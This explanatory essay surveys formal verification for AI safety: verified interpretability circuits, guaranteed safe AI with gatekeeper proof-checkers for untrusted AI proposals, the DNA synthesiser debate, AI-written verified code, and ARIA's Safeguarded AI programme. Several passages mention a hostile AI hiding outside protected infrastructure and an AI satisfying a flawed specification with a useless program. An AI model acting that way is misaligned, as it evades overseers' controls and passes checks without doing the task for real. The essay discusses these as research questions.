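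In the small network from the earlier sections, y = g − h with g = ReLU(x + 0.5) and h = ReLU(x), the neuron g alone looks like a circuit for negative inputs. With h fixed at 0, the output at x = −0.05 is 0.45, exactly as in the full network. But at x = 0.05 the circuit returns 0.55 and the full network returns 0.5. The test at −0.05 doesn't reveal that the two outputs differ as soon as x rises above 0.

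Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove that a circuit agrees with the network throughout a region. Write f for the full network and f_C for the circuit with everything else fixed. They require

‖f_C(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in the region.

To check this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. With δ = 0.01, the circuit in the example passes for x between −0.5 and −0.1 but fails for x between −0.15 and 0.05. A second guarantee replaces the fixed values with the full range of values the rest of the network can produce in the region, since a constant such as 0 may never occur there in use. On image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues found that tiny changes to the input could break the agreement between the network and circuits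 chosen by sampling.

They also want a circuit to contain nothing unnecessary, because a person who studies it will assume that every part matters. A circuit can have unnecessary parts even if removing any single part breaks it. In a simplified version of their example, a circuit computes x₂ + x₁ − x₁. Removing any one of the three terms changes the result, but x₂ alone gives the same result as all three. Ruling out such redundancy takes a lot of computation. Even guaranteeing only that no single part can be removed may take a number of verifier runs that grows with the square of the number of parts, so a network with 1,000 parts could need up to a million runs.

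A verified circuit can support a proof about behaviour. If the circuit's output stays at least δ below some limit throughout the region, the full network's output can't exceed that limit. But first proving that the two agree to within δ requires the verifier to analyse the whole network plus a copy of part of it. The method can make a proof more informative to people, but it doesn't let verifiers handle larger networks.

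Researchers may not even be able to find the mechanisms in large language models. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms fully. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proven difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had similarly turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

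Anthropic's team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company runs monitors based on them. These tools are increasingly needed because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey cautions that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Both teams were setting priorities, and neither has shown that a full account is impossible. But nobody can base a proof on a mechanism before finding it, so such proofs are unlikely for the largest models soon.

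### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Another approach leaves the network's internals alone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes safety guarantees built from three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable outcomes in terms of that model;
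- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The proof about the car in a crosswind has the same structure. Its world model consists of the equation of motion and the limits on the wind and the sensor error, and its specification is that the car stays on the road. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this to much larger settings, where outcomes are rarely certain, so a specification may have to limit a probability. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme on such methods, suggests limiting how much more likely harm becomes than if the system did nothing. This can be written as

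P(harm if it acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε.

An untrusted AI can propose an action or a design and supply a proof with it. A small program accepts the proposal only if the proof is valid, so nobody has to verify the AI's weights. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, as with Marabou's certificates.

In *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further, arguing that critical hardware and software should be designed so that particular failures are provably impossible. Testers can only try attacks they have thought of, and an AI more capable than the testers may think of others, but even that AI can't make a valid proof false. Their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that can't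 make certain pathogens.

### The dispute over the DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA to order, so a person or an AI system might use one to make a dangerous virus. People have meant two very different things by a provably safe synthesiser. The broad requirement is that

for every sequence s that the machine makes, s is harmless to people.

The narrow requirement is that

for every order s, if s contains a sequence on list L, the machine refuses s.

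Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, objects mainly to the broader promises. He argues that a proof applies to a mathematical description, which the world may not match. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

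Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the model that the broad requirement needs. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, artificially simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body's starting state would be just as hard. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

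Even with a valid proof, a buyer would have to check that their synthesiser matches the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. The problem is worse for a chatbot used over the internet, because users can't inspect the machine it runs on.

Omohundro agrees with most of these points but argues that engineers can design particular systems with verification in mind, even though they can't verify arbitrary ones. Physicists know the laws that govern everyday matter, and engineers have well-tested models based on them. Researchers are now writing some of these models in proof assistants. Omohundro also reported experts' forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which would make proofs easy to produce.

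The forecast has held up well, since AI has now produced original mathematics with machine-checked proofs, such as the 3-SAT result described earlier. Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proving, but he doubted that it would soon help with modelling and specification. Progress in mathematics doesn't show whether he was right about that. The laws of physics are also little help with the broad requirement, because nobody can calculate from them what a virus does to a body.

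Omohundro's reply is much stronger for the narrow requirement, because comparing an order with a list is ordinary programming, and engineers could prove that the program does it correctly without modelling cells. They would still have to inspect the physical machine, as Dickson says, and the proof wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

The same difference appears in software. To prove that a program withstands attack, engineers have to specify only the program and what an attacker can do to it. Proving that the program never harms anything else would require them to describe everything it might affect, including undiscovered flaws in other people's systems.

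### Weights, world models and tools

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a popular tool for property-based testing. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that he likes formal methods but that many papers claim too much for them. He rejects three reasons people give for relying on formal methods.

He considers it hopeless to reason about a model's weights. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verifiers can usefully handle, and he thinks that treating its rounded arithmetic as exact makes any conclusion irrelevant. The largest network in the 2026 competition was far smaller than that, which supports his point about size. He overstates the rounding problem, because a large enough margin can cover the error. Neither point affects the narrow requirement for the synthesiser, because an ordinary program does the screening and nobody has to verify the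 AI that places the order.

Adding a world model, in his view, only moves the difficulty, because someone now has to show that the model matches reality. A simple bound shows how much this matters. Let p be the proved limit on the probability of harm if the world model is right, and q the probability that it is wrong in some important way. Then

P(harm) ≤ p + q.

If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the bound is about one in a hundred, and a better proof would barely improve it. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

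He applies this objection to the broad requirement for DNA, which he says would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't even know what much of the RNA in the human body does. The objection is weaker against the narrow requirement but still applies, because biologists must decide which sequences belong on the list, and that decision is threat modelling. A proof ensures that the machine enforces their decision, which is worthwhile as long as work on the proof doesn't distract from the list.

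The third reason is the hope that verified software, written with the help of AI, could make general-purpose AI unnecessary. Hatfield-Dodds favours such software but doubts it would outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some risk from learned systems would remain. He also points out that a user can easily turn a tool into an agent by asking it for the best next action, having a robot carry out the answer, and putting both steps in a loop.

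A verified synthesiser would still be useful, because it would refuse a listed sequence whether the order came from a person, a tool or an agent. But it would not stop an agent from finding an unverified machine or causing harm in some other way. Omohundro accepts that a hostile AI could hide outside the protected infrastructure, and thinks the years before such protection is universal would be the most dangerous.

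### Having AI write verified software

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes how verified software might replace powerful neural networks. Developers would use the networks to discover knowledge and algorithms but would not deploy the networks themselves. A person would write a formal specification, and the AI would write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Tegmark calls this "vericoding", in contrast to vibe coding. The program and the proof may be too long for anyone to read, but he says a proof checker needs only about 300 lines of Python.

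The talk gives success rates for two tasks. In the easier one, a person has already written the program and the AI only has to prove it correct. The success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. In the full task, where the AI writes both the program and the proof, it was:

| Language | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Lean | 27% |
| Rust | 44% |
| Dafny | 82% |

Part of the gap probably arises because Dafny searches for much of the proof automatically, while Lean requires more of it to be written out. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the rates are probably higher now.

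A success here means that the program meets the specification as written. Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could easily prove it. If the specification also requires the output to be as long as the input, a program that returns a list of zeros still meets it. The specification has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If a benchmark's specification has an error like this, a useless program can count as a success, so a success rate can't show how many of the programs do what people wanted.

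Sorting has a short, complete specification, but many useful programs don't. Tegmark mentions work on verifying the messaging app Signal, where people can state precisely who should be able to read a message. He also imagines a researcher who discovers a new way to fly a rocket to a space station. Engineers would ask for the method as a program and verify it, rather than have the researcher steer. This seems workable for rockets, whose motion obeys well-understood equations. But a program extracted from an image classifier would have no complete specification to verify it against.

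The plan also depends on how much of a network's knowledge can be converted into ordinary code. Tegmark conjectures that this share grows with intelligence, so that systems close to superintelligence would be very good at converting what they know. The success rates don't test this, because they come from tasks for which people had already written specifications. If the conjecture is false, developers who follow the plan will have to give up some of their networks' abilities, while competitors may keep using theirs.

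### Whether incompleteness rules out such proofs

Some critics argue that verified AI is mathematically impossible. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any sound proof system that covers enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies a later version of this idea to AI.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most million-bit strings have a complexity of about a million because no program much shorter than the string can print them.

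In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that a sound proof system can't prove K(x) > n for any string x once n is large enough. Suppose it could do so for n = 1,000,000. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes K(x) > 1,000,000 for some x, and print that x. If the search routine and the rules of the proof system take 10,000 bits, storing n takes only a few dozen more. The program would therefore print x using little more than 10,000 bits, which contradicts the proof that x requires over a million.

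Hasan encodes a single AI decision as a string x that contains the input, the output and a safety policy, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. He proves that, for large enough n, no sound system can prove

P(x) and K(x) > n.

This is correct, and it follows from Chaitin's argument whatever P means. Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity. But this doesn't follow, because a verifier only has to prove P(x), not that the record of the decision is hard to compress.

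Suppose a car's sensors record a million random bits, and the car then chooses a speed of 20 under a policy that allows at most 30. The record almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, but the proof of compliance is that 20 is less than 30. The same holds for every policy that a program can check on a single case, because running the check produces the proof, however complex the case is.

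Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output, much as in the guaranteed safe AI proposal. His theorem allows this, but if his broader conclusion were true, some complex, compliant outputs would have no proof in the chosen proof system.

Verification has limits for policies about everything a program might ever do. No method can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Omohundro answers that nobody has to verify every program. A developer can require, for example, that every loop have a fixed maximum number of repetitions, and any program that obeys the rule is certain to stop. The rule also rejects some programs that would have stopped anyway. A checker can accept only safe programs, but because of incompleteness it will also reject some safe ones. This problem doesn't arise for ReLU networks on bounded inputs, because branch and bound always determines whether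 a property holds if it has enough time.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has allocated £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which began as an attempt to put much of the guaranteed safe AI proposal into practice. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check what it proposes.

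The plan has since changed considerably. Ammann explains that by May 2026 timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA also cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project and moved the money into tools for modelling and proof. In an interview, ARIA (2025) attributed the decision to the progress of frontier models. The programme's leaders expected that many of the abilities they had meant to fund would arrive anyway, and thought they would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

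Cybersecurity is now the first application of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme. A rolling call on the programme's page invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, under clearly stated assumptions. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. These attacks can expose a wrong assumption that no proof would reveal.

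Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme, as a precedent. Its verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board. The effort needed to write proofs has grown steeply with the size of a system, and ARIA is betting that AI can change this.

The theoretical work still includes proofs about AI systems themselves. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active projects on certifying AI agents and on a logic for verified machine learning. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who helped create safeNLP, leads the logic project with Robert Atkey. A project on faster methods for verifying neural networks has closed.

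The programme treats several of the critics' objections as research problems. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, more will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so ARIA is funding tools that help people write and audit them. The plan also calls for ways to show an outsider that a proof applies to a particular system, which was Dickson's worry about the synthesiser on the bench. It leaves open how trustworthy AI agents must be for this to work. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
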